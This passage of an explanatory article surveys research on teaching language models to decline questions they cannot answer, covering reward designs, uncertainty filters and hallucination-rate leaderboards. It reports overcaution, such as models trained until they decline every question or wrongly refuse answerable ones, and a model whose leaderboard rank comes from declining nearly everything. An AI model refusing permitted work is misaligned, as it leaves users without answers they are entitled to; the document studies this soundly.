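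| Abstain-Test | 48.8% → 57.2% | 18.8% → 20.4% | 9.4% → 68.1% |
| Abstain-QA | 52.9% → 53.3% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 30.0% → 40.1% |
| SelfAware | Not reported | Not reported | 82.3% → 91.4% |

On Abstain-Test, the original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. After training, it declined more than two-thirds of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declined only slightly more of the answerable ones than before. It also correctly explained the problem with 55.1% of all unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%.

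After training, the model declined 58.7 percentage points more often on Abstain-Test, which draws on the same sources as the training data. The increase was only 10.1 points on Abstain-QA and 9.1 on SelfAware, which the researchers did not use in training. The trained model scored much higher on SelfAware than on Abstain-QA mainly because the original model already declined 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Abstain-QA is a multiple-choice test, and the researchers removed its "I don't know" option, which may have made the model more likely to pick one of the remaining choices.

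Learning to decline also left the model less accurate on answerable questions than it would otherwise have been, which the before-and-after comparison doesn't show. When the researchers left unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy on answerable ones reached 67.5%, about 10 points higher than in the full version, and wrongful declining fell to 0.5%. But the model then declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. When they instead removed the penalty for wrongful declining, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

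Prompting alone achieved much of the same effect. Given five worked examples, one of them an unanswerable question, the original model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones. The model could therefore already recognize many of the unanswerable questions, and training mainly taught it to decline them. Its accuracy with the prompt was 50.4%, so the trained version was still better overall.

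### Rewarding a model for knowing its limits

A simpler reward gives the same credit for declining any question, so nobody has to label questions as answerable or unanswerable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns r. If a model is 40% sure of its answer, answering has an expected reward of

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

| Reward for declining, r | Expected reward for answering | Better choice |
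|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Decline |

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns r, the model should answer only if its confidence is above r. Many researchers instead give −1 for a wrong answer. On that scale, a reward of d for declining sets the threshold at (1 + d)/2. If d is 0, the threshold is 50%, so a model that is 40% sure should decline.

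Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to say "I don't know" without a separate measure of the model's confidence. In GRPO, a common method, the model produces a group of responses to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", with rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The average is −2/11, or about −0.18, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. If the model later gets six right and four wrong, the average rises to 0.18 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. The model's current success rate thus replaces the fixed labels used in R-Tuning.

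### Raising the reward for declining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer, while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

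| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: correct | Declined | Wrong | Qwen: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 0.0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 46.4% | 60.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |

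When the reward for declining rose from −0.25 to 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points and its correct answers by 12. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have lowered its correct answers by about 22 points, so the extra questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

Granite declined every question when the reward for saying "I don't know" was 0.3. When that reward was 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right. If it had kept answering them at the higher reward, its average reward would have been about 0.33 per question, only slightly more than the 0.30 for declining everything.

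The test set had only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The overall trend is clear, but small differences between rows are not reliable.

Rewarding Granite did not change how often it declined open-ended maths problems. The original model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. The film-quote experiments by Clay and colleagues failed for the same reason when a model never produced the target line.

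Jha and colleagues then instruction-tuned Granite to decline before starting reinforcement learning. They tried two sets of labels, with the same reward of −0.5 for declining.

| Questions relabelled "I don't know" | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Those the model had got wrong | 21.3% | 44.4% | 33.7% |

The random labels worked better, although they contain no information about what the model knows. The researchers attribute this to the number of "I don't know" labels. After instruction tuning on its own errors, the model declined about 60% of questions, compared with about 30% after random labelling, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The comparison therefore suggests that too many "I don't know" labels can outweigh the benefit of matching labels to the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that matching is useless.

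### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a version that also gave −1 for declining. In the tests without search results, Llama answered 20.5% of questions wrongly with the first reward, compared with 63.3% when declining was penalised. Among questions it didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining was about 30%, compared with 100%. Its accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the reward that penalised declining, but only 1.1 points lower than before training. Qwen's accuracy was about 4 points lower than before training.

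The best reward for declining depends on how much an error matters. The researchers tried three such rewards when training Llama on CRAG with search results in the prompt.

| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for declining because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is not surprising, because the score uses the same weights as that reward. If the score also gave half a point for each declined question, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, about 52 to 49.

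The researchers also tried giving a full point for declining questions that the model had failed in all 256 initial attempts. The average truthfulness score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

The method also depends on an accurate checker. Wei and colleagues normally used another language model to mark the answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based program, Llama declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. Such a program can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and training that rarely rewards correct answers does little to encourage answering.

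### Why training can collapse into constant declining

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same reward as in the worked example: 1 for success, r for declining and 0 for an error. With r = 0.4 and a standard reinforcement learning method, they trained a small Qwen3 base model on maths problems until it declined all of them.

A model that solves few problems at first gets more reward by declining, so training makes declining more likely. As it attempts fewer problems, it also produces fewer correct solutions for training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for outcomes other than declining. Once a model declines 99.9% of the time, training barely changes it, even if it could learn to solve many of the problems.

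Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − r) log P(correct) + r log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the probability of a correct answer approaches zero, which strongly pushes the model to resume solving problems. It also leads the model to guess somewhat more. For a single problem that the model solves in a share s of its attempts, this objective is highest if the model always answers when s is at least r, and otherwise answers with probability (1 − r)/(1 − s). With s = 0.4 and r = 0.6, the model should answer two-thirds of the time, whereas the ordinary expected reward is highest if it always declines.

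Arora and colleagues trained one model to work at five levels of caution, each with its own reward for declining. A line in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing," set the level. On AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when told always to answer, and 8.9% of the time at the most cautious setting. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 points, so about 96% of the additional problems it declined were ones it would have got wrong. Declining the same number at random could have lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

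### Knowledge or surface features?

Models can learn to decline based on their own ability, at least on questions like those in training. The AIME results are good evidence of this because every problem had an answer, so the model could not decide when to decline by looking for a flaw in the problem. Wei and colleagues provide further good evidence from CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. The TruthRL model declined 84.5% of them, while models trained only for accuracy gave wrong answers to nearly all. The evidence is weaker for new kinds of question, especially for instruction tuning.

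*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of questions about a robot's surroundings, gives the clearest case of a model relying on surface features. Whether a question is answerable can depend on what the robot sees, but instruction-tuned models gave the same response to a question across different scenes. Simple classifiers given only the text performed as well, and words such as "who" and "design" had a disproportionate effect on whether the models declined. The models had learned which questions tended to be unanswerable in the training data and did not use the scene.

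R-Tuning also generalised poorly when Wei and colleagues moved from factual questions to GSM8K, the test of school-level maths. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, so the tendency to decline carried over to maths without the ability to decline selectively.

TruthRL's model avoided that mistake, solving 84.6% of the problems, declining 2.7% and answering 12.7% wrongly. Of the problems it didn't solve, it answered 82% wrongly instead of declining, compared with 96% before training. Training on factual questions therefore did little to help the model recognize which maths problems it would get wrong.

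*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found similar limits after training on questions about facts that change over time. Instruction tuning made the models somewhat better at declining to answer questions on other subjects, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident on those subjects. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which declining learned through instruction tuning did not transfer well to new domains and models.

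Arora and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They took the model they had trained on maths and tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers history, medicine and other subjects. They measured F1, which combines recall R and precision P as

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Its average F1 rose from 0.472 at r = 0.2, one of the less cautious settings, to 0.677 at r = 0.8, the most cautious. An ordinary post-trained Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590. The prompt clearly affected how often the model declined outside maths, but the average alone does not show that the model was good at choosing which questions to decline, because a model can raise its F1 by declining indiscriminately. If half of a test's questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667.

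A better test would use answerable and unanswerable questions that look alike. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features that its wiki documented only after March 2025. They used the same procedure for both kinds of question and chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

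One question is how much protection copper horse armor provides. The armor is real and provides 4 points, but Qwen3 32B responded that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide none. AbstentionBench counts correcting a false premise as abstention, so training on similar questions could reward a model for challenging unfamiliar names. DeclineCraft counts denying that a real item exists as an error. Without search results, the 27 models tested denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses to the questions about newer features.

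## Filters that withhold a model's answer

An operator who wants fewer wrong answers can filter a model's output without changing the model. The model's tendency to complete text when it should decline then stays as strong as before. A filter may replace an invented birthday with "I can't answer that reliably", but anyone who runs the model without the filter will see the invented date.

Content classifiers look for forbidden material, text-matching filters look for copies of known text, and uncertainty checks estimate whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Only uncertainty checks make a system decline for lack of knowledge.

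### Forbidden content and copied text

A content classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to a prohibited category, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the system blocks the text if the estimate is too high. Operators can apply the classifier to the user's request, the model's response or both. The moderation of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the comparison of thirty-two models probably used a filter of this kind.

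Such a classifier lets through false statements on permitted subjects. Lin mentions two legal cases about such errors. *Mata v. Avianca* exposed court citations that an AI system had made up, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot. Neither kind of error is prohibited content. A classifier can also block true statements on prohibited subjects.

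A text-matching filter compares a model's output with a stored collection, such as copyrighted books or private records, and blocks anything that matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stopped every exact copy of the training text. The model still produced slightly altered training text, because the filter blocked particular strings without removing what the model had memorized. According to Lin's 2026 article, models reproduce some passages, especially boilerplate and famous ones, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. An invented birthday or court case usually matches no stored text, so the filter lets it through, although the filter might block an accurate quotation.

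### Measuring disagreement between answers

When a model gives different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with three dates for one birthday, it may be guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

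One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. A model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "KRAS G12C" and "The drug targets KRAS G12C" count as the same answer.
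3. The system calculates the entropy of the groups,

SE = − Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

If six of the ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. An operator chooses a limit, and the system withholds the answer whenever the entropy exceeds it. This version only counts answers. The full version also uses the model's token probabilities, but the two performed similarly.

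Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using tuned versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, which means it still rated the wrong answer as more certain in roughly one pair out of five. An entropy measure that ignored meaning averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

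Two long responses may agree on some claims but not others, so for biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. The semantic entropy of these answers was better at identifying false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Mistakes in the grouping step can make the filter withhold a correct answer. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and flagged the response as a confabulation, although the year was correct each time.

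### What users gain and lose

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a filter withholds 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The user then sees 630 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the error rate among visible answers falls from 30% to 8.7%. The filter also hides 70 right answers from the user.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy to filter Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of trivia questions. Qwen3-8B is an open reasoning model from 2025. At one threshold, the filter withheld 21.9% of the answers, and 83.6% of those were wrong. The table shows these results per 1,000 answers.

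| | Hypothetical filter | Semantic entropy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 300 | 329 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 240 (80%) | 183 (56%) |
| Right answers withheld | 70 (10%) | 36 (5%) |
| Right answers shown | 630 | 635 |
| Wrong answers shown | 60 | 146 |
| Error rate among answers shown | 8.7% | 19% |

The real filter withheld fewer right answers but let through almost half of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would have withheld more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

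### Adjusting how often a system declines

Zhang and colleagues used such filters to test whether training a model to decline has any advantage over checking its answers afterwards. They measured coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions, so they set each filter's threshold to match the trained model's coverage.

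At a given coverage c, the risk is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the example with 1,000 answers, c is 0.69, G_ans is 0 because the filter doesn't change any answers, and G_dis is 240/310, or 77%. The formula gives 0.435 − 0.348, or 8.7%.

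The researchers first compared filters with TruthRL, the method that rewards a model separately for declining. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% when the model judged its own answers, and 59.5% for a filter based on token probabilities. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline, but it had a lower overall risk because training had also improved its answers.

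Zhang and colleagues then tried to get both benefits. They trained each model for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then added a filter. The filter was either semantic entropy or a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. The table shows the average risk for each approach, with every filter matched to the coverage of the trained method in its row. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method for teaching models to decline.

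| Method trained to decline | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, original model | Semantic entropy after accuracy training | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (reward of 0 for declining) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training with a probe had the lowest average risk in all three comparisons, but its risk averaged only 1.5 percentage points less than that of three versions of TruthRL. It had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5 points lower. Its risk was slightly higher than TruthRL's on the other two models.

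The filter's clearer advantage is that an operator can change its threshold at any time, so a medical service and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining, its coverage usually changed by less than 5 points. The same rewards had a larger effect in the original TruthRL experiments, but each change still requires a new training run. An operator can add a filter to a model trained to decline, but the filter can't recover answers the model declined to give.

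Even the best combination left many errors. At TruthRL's coverage, which averaged 56%, 26% of the answers the probe let through were wrong, and this share ranged from 11% to 39% across models and question sets. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model and its probe on questions from the same set they used for testing, so the results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar subjects. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a similar classifier became less accurate when the test questions differed from its training data.

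Accuracy training can also weaken the signals that filters use. It raised every model's accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but token probabilities, self-evaluation and semantic entropy often became worse at separating Llama 3.1's right answers from its wrong ones. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

If a model gives the same answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address such repeated errors, which a model may learn from false training data or make through faulty reasoning. The filter would therefore let through a model's answer to an altered riddle if the model gave the original riddle's punchline every time. Similarly, the two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested would let through any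 mistake that a model made twice.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers that a model keeps repeating. They asked four open models each question 15 more times and called a wrong answer self-consistent if every new answer had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. Because semantic entropy treats variation in meaning as uncertainty, a right answer can at best tie with a perfectly repeated wrong one, and it looks less certain if any of its repetitions differ.

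Suppose half of the 300 wrong answers in the earlier example are repeated errors that the filter never catches. If it still catches 80% of the others and withholds 10% of the right answers, the user sees 630 right answers and 180 wrong ones. The error rate is then 22% instead of 8.7%.

Wrong answers that a model repeats every time can be common, though the rate varies by model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which three open models answered financial questions, then answered each one eight more times. Answers were both wrong and unanimous 19% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma 2 9B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B got about 30% of the questions wrong, so a filter that accepted every unanimous answer would have passed more than half of its errors. On a second set of questions, the three models gave wrong, unanimous answers 4% to 7% of the time.

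Post-training appears to make confident errors more frequent. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the tuned models each gave 560 to 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions. In a separate test of three pairs, the tuned models still gave 4 to 14 times as many without the chat template, so the prompt format explains only part of the increase.

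These near-certain errors made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, but they matter a great deal for a filter with a fixed threshold. If an operator showed only answers with a probability of at least 0.95, about 4% of the visible answers from the base version of Mistral 7B would be wrong, compared with 25% from the tuned version. The operator would therefore need to choose a new threshold after post-training, and even then probability might separate right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

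Huang and colleagues also sampled new answers to the questions on which the tuned models had made near-certain errors, and the model repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. They report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. The drop probably reflects near-certain answers rather than tuned models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues obtained scores of about 0.8 on tuned models, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong.

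Reasoning before answering can make errors more uniform too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match,

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

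where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them gave answer a. If a model gives five wrong answers and three are the same, C is 6/20, or 0.3.

Reasoning increased this probability in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.13. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users therefore saw fewer errors, but comparing answers was less likely to reveal the remaining ones.

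Reasoning also reversed one confidence signal. A high token probability predicted that the smaller model's answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when it was on. A filter tuned for one mode could therefore withhold right answers and let wrong ones through in the other.

Errors in long responses may also be harder to detect when they follow other errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. Once the text contains a false statement, further false details can become its likely continuation, so the model may vary them less. This is a preliminary result from small models.

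### Using a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly got wrong. They therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a probe on both models' internal states.

The combined probe detected self-consistent errors better in every test, scoring between 0.79 and 0.93, compared with between 0.69 and 0.86 using the original model alone. The gain was usually larger when the second model was bigger and from a different series, though even a model with 3 billion parameters helped. This check requires access to the second model's internal state and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It is also less likely to catch a misconception that both models learned from similar training text.

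## More data and larger models compared with post-training

Filtering a model's answers adds no facts to those it has learned, and training it to decline adds few. Larger models trained on more text learn more facts, so they give fewer wrong answers. For example, a model that has learned a person's birthday doesn't have to guess it. So far, however, scale has not reliably made models decline the questions they still can't answer.

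One formula covers both effects. If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly, and answers a share h of the remaining questions wrongly, then wrong answers make up

w = (1 − c) · h

of all questions. Suppose c is 30% and h is 80%, so that w is 56%. Doubling c to 60% reduces w to 32%, and halving h to 40% reduces it to 28%. The two changes remove about the same number of errors, but the first model gives twice as many correct answers as the second, which declines 42% of the questions.

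### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures c and h separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built it from 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One question asks how much heat a short ton of coal coke produces, and another which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

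GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). For the question about coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

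The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. The test's hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

This rate is the wrong-answer share with partially correct answers added to the denominator, so it is slightly lower. For example, a model that gets 40 questions right, 4 partially right and 36 wrong, and declines 20, has a rate of 36/60, or 60%, and a wrong-answer share of 36/56, or 64%. Below, "rate" means the measure that includes partially correct answers.

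Because the prompt invites models to decline, the results don't show how often they would guess if a user simply asked the question. The grader is also lenient towards some hedged answers. Its instructions are to mark a response as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but then names two possible philosophers, one of them correct.

A model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

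### Accuracy and guessing in larger models

Among open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently have lower rates. Some small models, including Nvidia's Nemotron Nano with 9 billion parameters, had a higher index than models of similar or greater size.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of March 2026 lists accuracy and hallucination rate for about 250 models and settings, including different sizes of model from the same series. The table compares the sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, excluding runs marked as non-reasoning. The share of answers that were wrong, and the share that were partial or declined, can be calculated from the two published figures.

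| Qwen3.5, total parameters | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 12.8% | 69.5% | 17.7% | 79.7% |
| 9 billion | 14.7% | 70.3% | 15.0% | 82.4% |
| 27 billion | 21.0% | 63.0% | 16.0% | 79.7% |
| 35 billion | 20.5% | 66.8% | 12.7% | 84.0% |
| 122 billion | 24.7% | 64.3% | 11.0% | 85.5% |
| 397 billion | 31.4% | 61.1% | 7.5% | 89.1% |

The largest model gave fewer wrong answers than the smallest, although it guessed more often when it didn't know. If it had guessed at the smallest model's rate of 79.7%, its extra knowledge would have cut wrong answers from 69.5% to 54.7% of all questions. Its higher guessing rate added back 6.4 points. The guessing rate does not always rise with size in this series. With reasoning switched off, the rates for the four largest models, in order of size, were 74%, 92%, 89% and 80%.

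Other series show no steady trend in the rate either.

| Series | Size | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 3.6% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 7.8% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 12.5% | 90% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.6 billion | 5.5% | 92% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 14 billion | 15.0% | 75% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 32 billion | 17.3% | 82% |
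| Qwen3, reasoning on | 235 billion | 18.4% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 8.1% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70 billion | 19.4% | 75% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement gives a rate of 51% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. This is lower than the rate for the 70-billion-parameter model but higher than the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model.

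Across all the listed models, accuracy predicts the rate just as poorly. Rates ranged from 32% to 94% among models that got fewer than 6% of the questions right, and from 50% to 92% among the four settings that got more than half right.

These rates are hard to compare across models because each covers only the questions that model failed. A larger model has usually learned the easier facts, so the questions it fails are more obscure than those a small model fails. It may also know something about the subject of each of these questions, which could make a guess seem more reasonable. A fairer test would compare two sizes on questions that both fail, but the published totals don't allow this.

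### The same pretraining with different post-training

Several developers have post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models differently, so researchers can vary size and post-training separately. Hermes 4, from Nous Research, comes in two sizes, each with reasoning on or off.

| Model built on Llama 3.1 | Parameters | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 70 billion | 16.5% | 68.8% |
| Instruct (Meta) | 70 billion | 19.4% | 74.7% |
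| Hermes 4, reasoning off | 70 billion | 18.2% | 80.1% |
| Hermes 4, reasoning on | 70 billion | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Hermes 4, reasoning off | 405 billion | 26.3% | 80.4% |
| Hermes 4, reasoning on | 405 billion | 30.2% | 94.8% |

Among the models compared here, post-training and settings affected how often a model guessed more than size did. Making Hermes 4 almost six times larger raised its accuracy by 7 to 8 points but changed its guessing rate by less than a point. Turning reasoning on raised the guessing rate by about 15 points in both sizes. With reasoning off, the rate ranged from 69% to 80% among models with 70 billion parameters. At 405 billion, it was 51% for Meta's version at launch and 80% for Hermes.

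Reasoning does not always increase guessing. It reduced Claude 4 Sonnet's guessing rate from 41% to 29%. GPT-5 mini's rate was 88% at its lowest reasoning setting, 42% at medium and 54% at high, while its accuracy rose only from 18% to 24%. All three settings use the same model, so its size and pretraining cannot explain the 46-point difference between the lowest and medium settings.

The rate can fall sharply without any gain in knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 55.9% of the questions right and had a rate of 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 55.3% right and had a rate of 50%. On 6,000 questions, the newer model gave 39 fewer correct answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones. Google has not published enough about the two models to show what caused the change. An increase in size would normally have raised accuracy too, so a change in post-training is the more likely explanation.

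### Rates from November 2025 to November 2026

The lowest rates on the leaderboard fell considerably within a year.

| Date | Version | Lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku 26%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 48%, Claude 4.1 Opus 48% |
| March 2026 | 1 | Claude 4.5 Haiku 25%, Grok 3 mini 25% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Grok 4.20 17% and 22% (two releases), MiMo-V2.5-Pro 25% |
| September 2026 | 1 | MiniCPM5-1B 1%, G9v3-3B 12%, G9v3-39A5B 13% |
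| November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |

The Artificial Analysis announcement gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as both 28% and 26%, and the research paper gives 26%. The March leaderboard's summary lists Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0%. These zeros are probably missing data, because Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch and neither model appears in the leaderboard's full lists of accuracy and rates.

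The table also describes only the best models. In March, about three-quarters of the listed models and settings had rates of 70% or more. By April, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Grok 4.20 had reached a rate of 17%, but GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, answering 57% of the questions correctly.

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September. Its rate of 1% means that it gave wrong answers to roughly 60 of the 6,000 questions. A model that small can't have known many of the answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size, got 6.9% of all questions right in March, and only a tenth of the answers it gave were correct. If MiniCPM5-1B had been right equally often when it answered, it would have attempted about 67 questions and got 7 right. Even if it had matched Llama's total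 of correct answers, it would have attempted only about 8% of the questions. Its low rate is therefore a sign that it declined nearly every question, and is little evidence of whether it can tell what it knows.

At least one of the newest leaders, Gemini 4 Carbon, does not have this problem. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that had become too easy for leading models. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard notes that most models score lower on this version because the questions changed, not because the models got worse.

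The new version probably affects accuracy more than the rate, because deleted questions that a model had answered correctly never counted towards its rate. But they could have counted towards the rates of weaker models, so small differences between the versions mean little.

The highest index on version 1.1 belongs to Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54. Since its rate is 11%, its accuracy must satisfy

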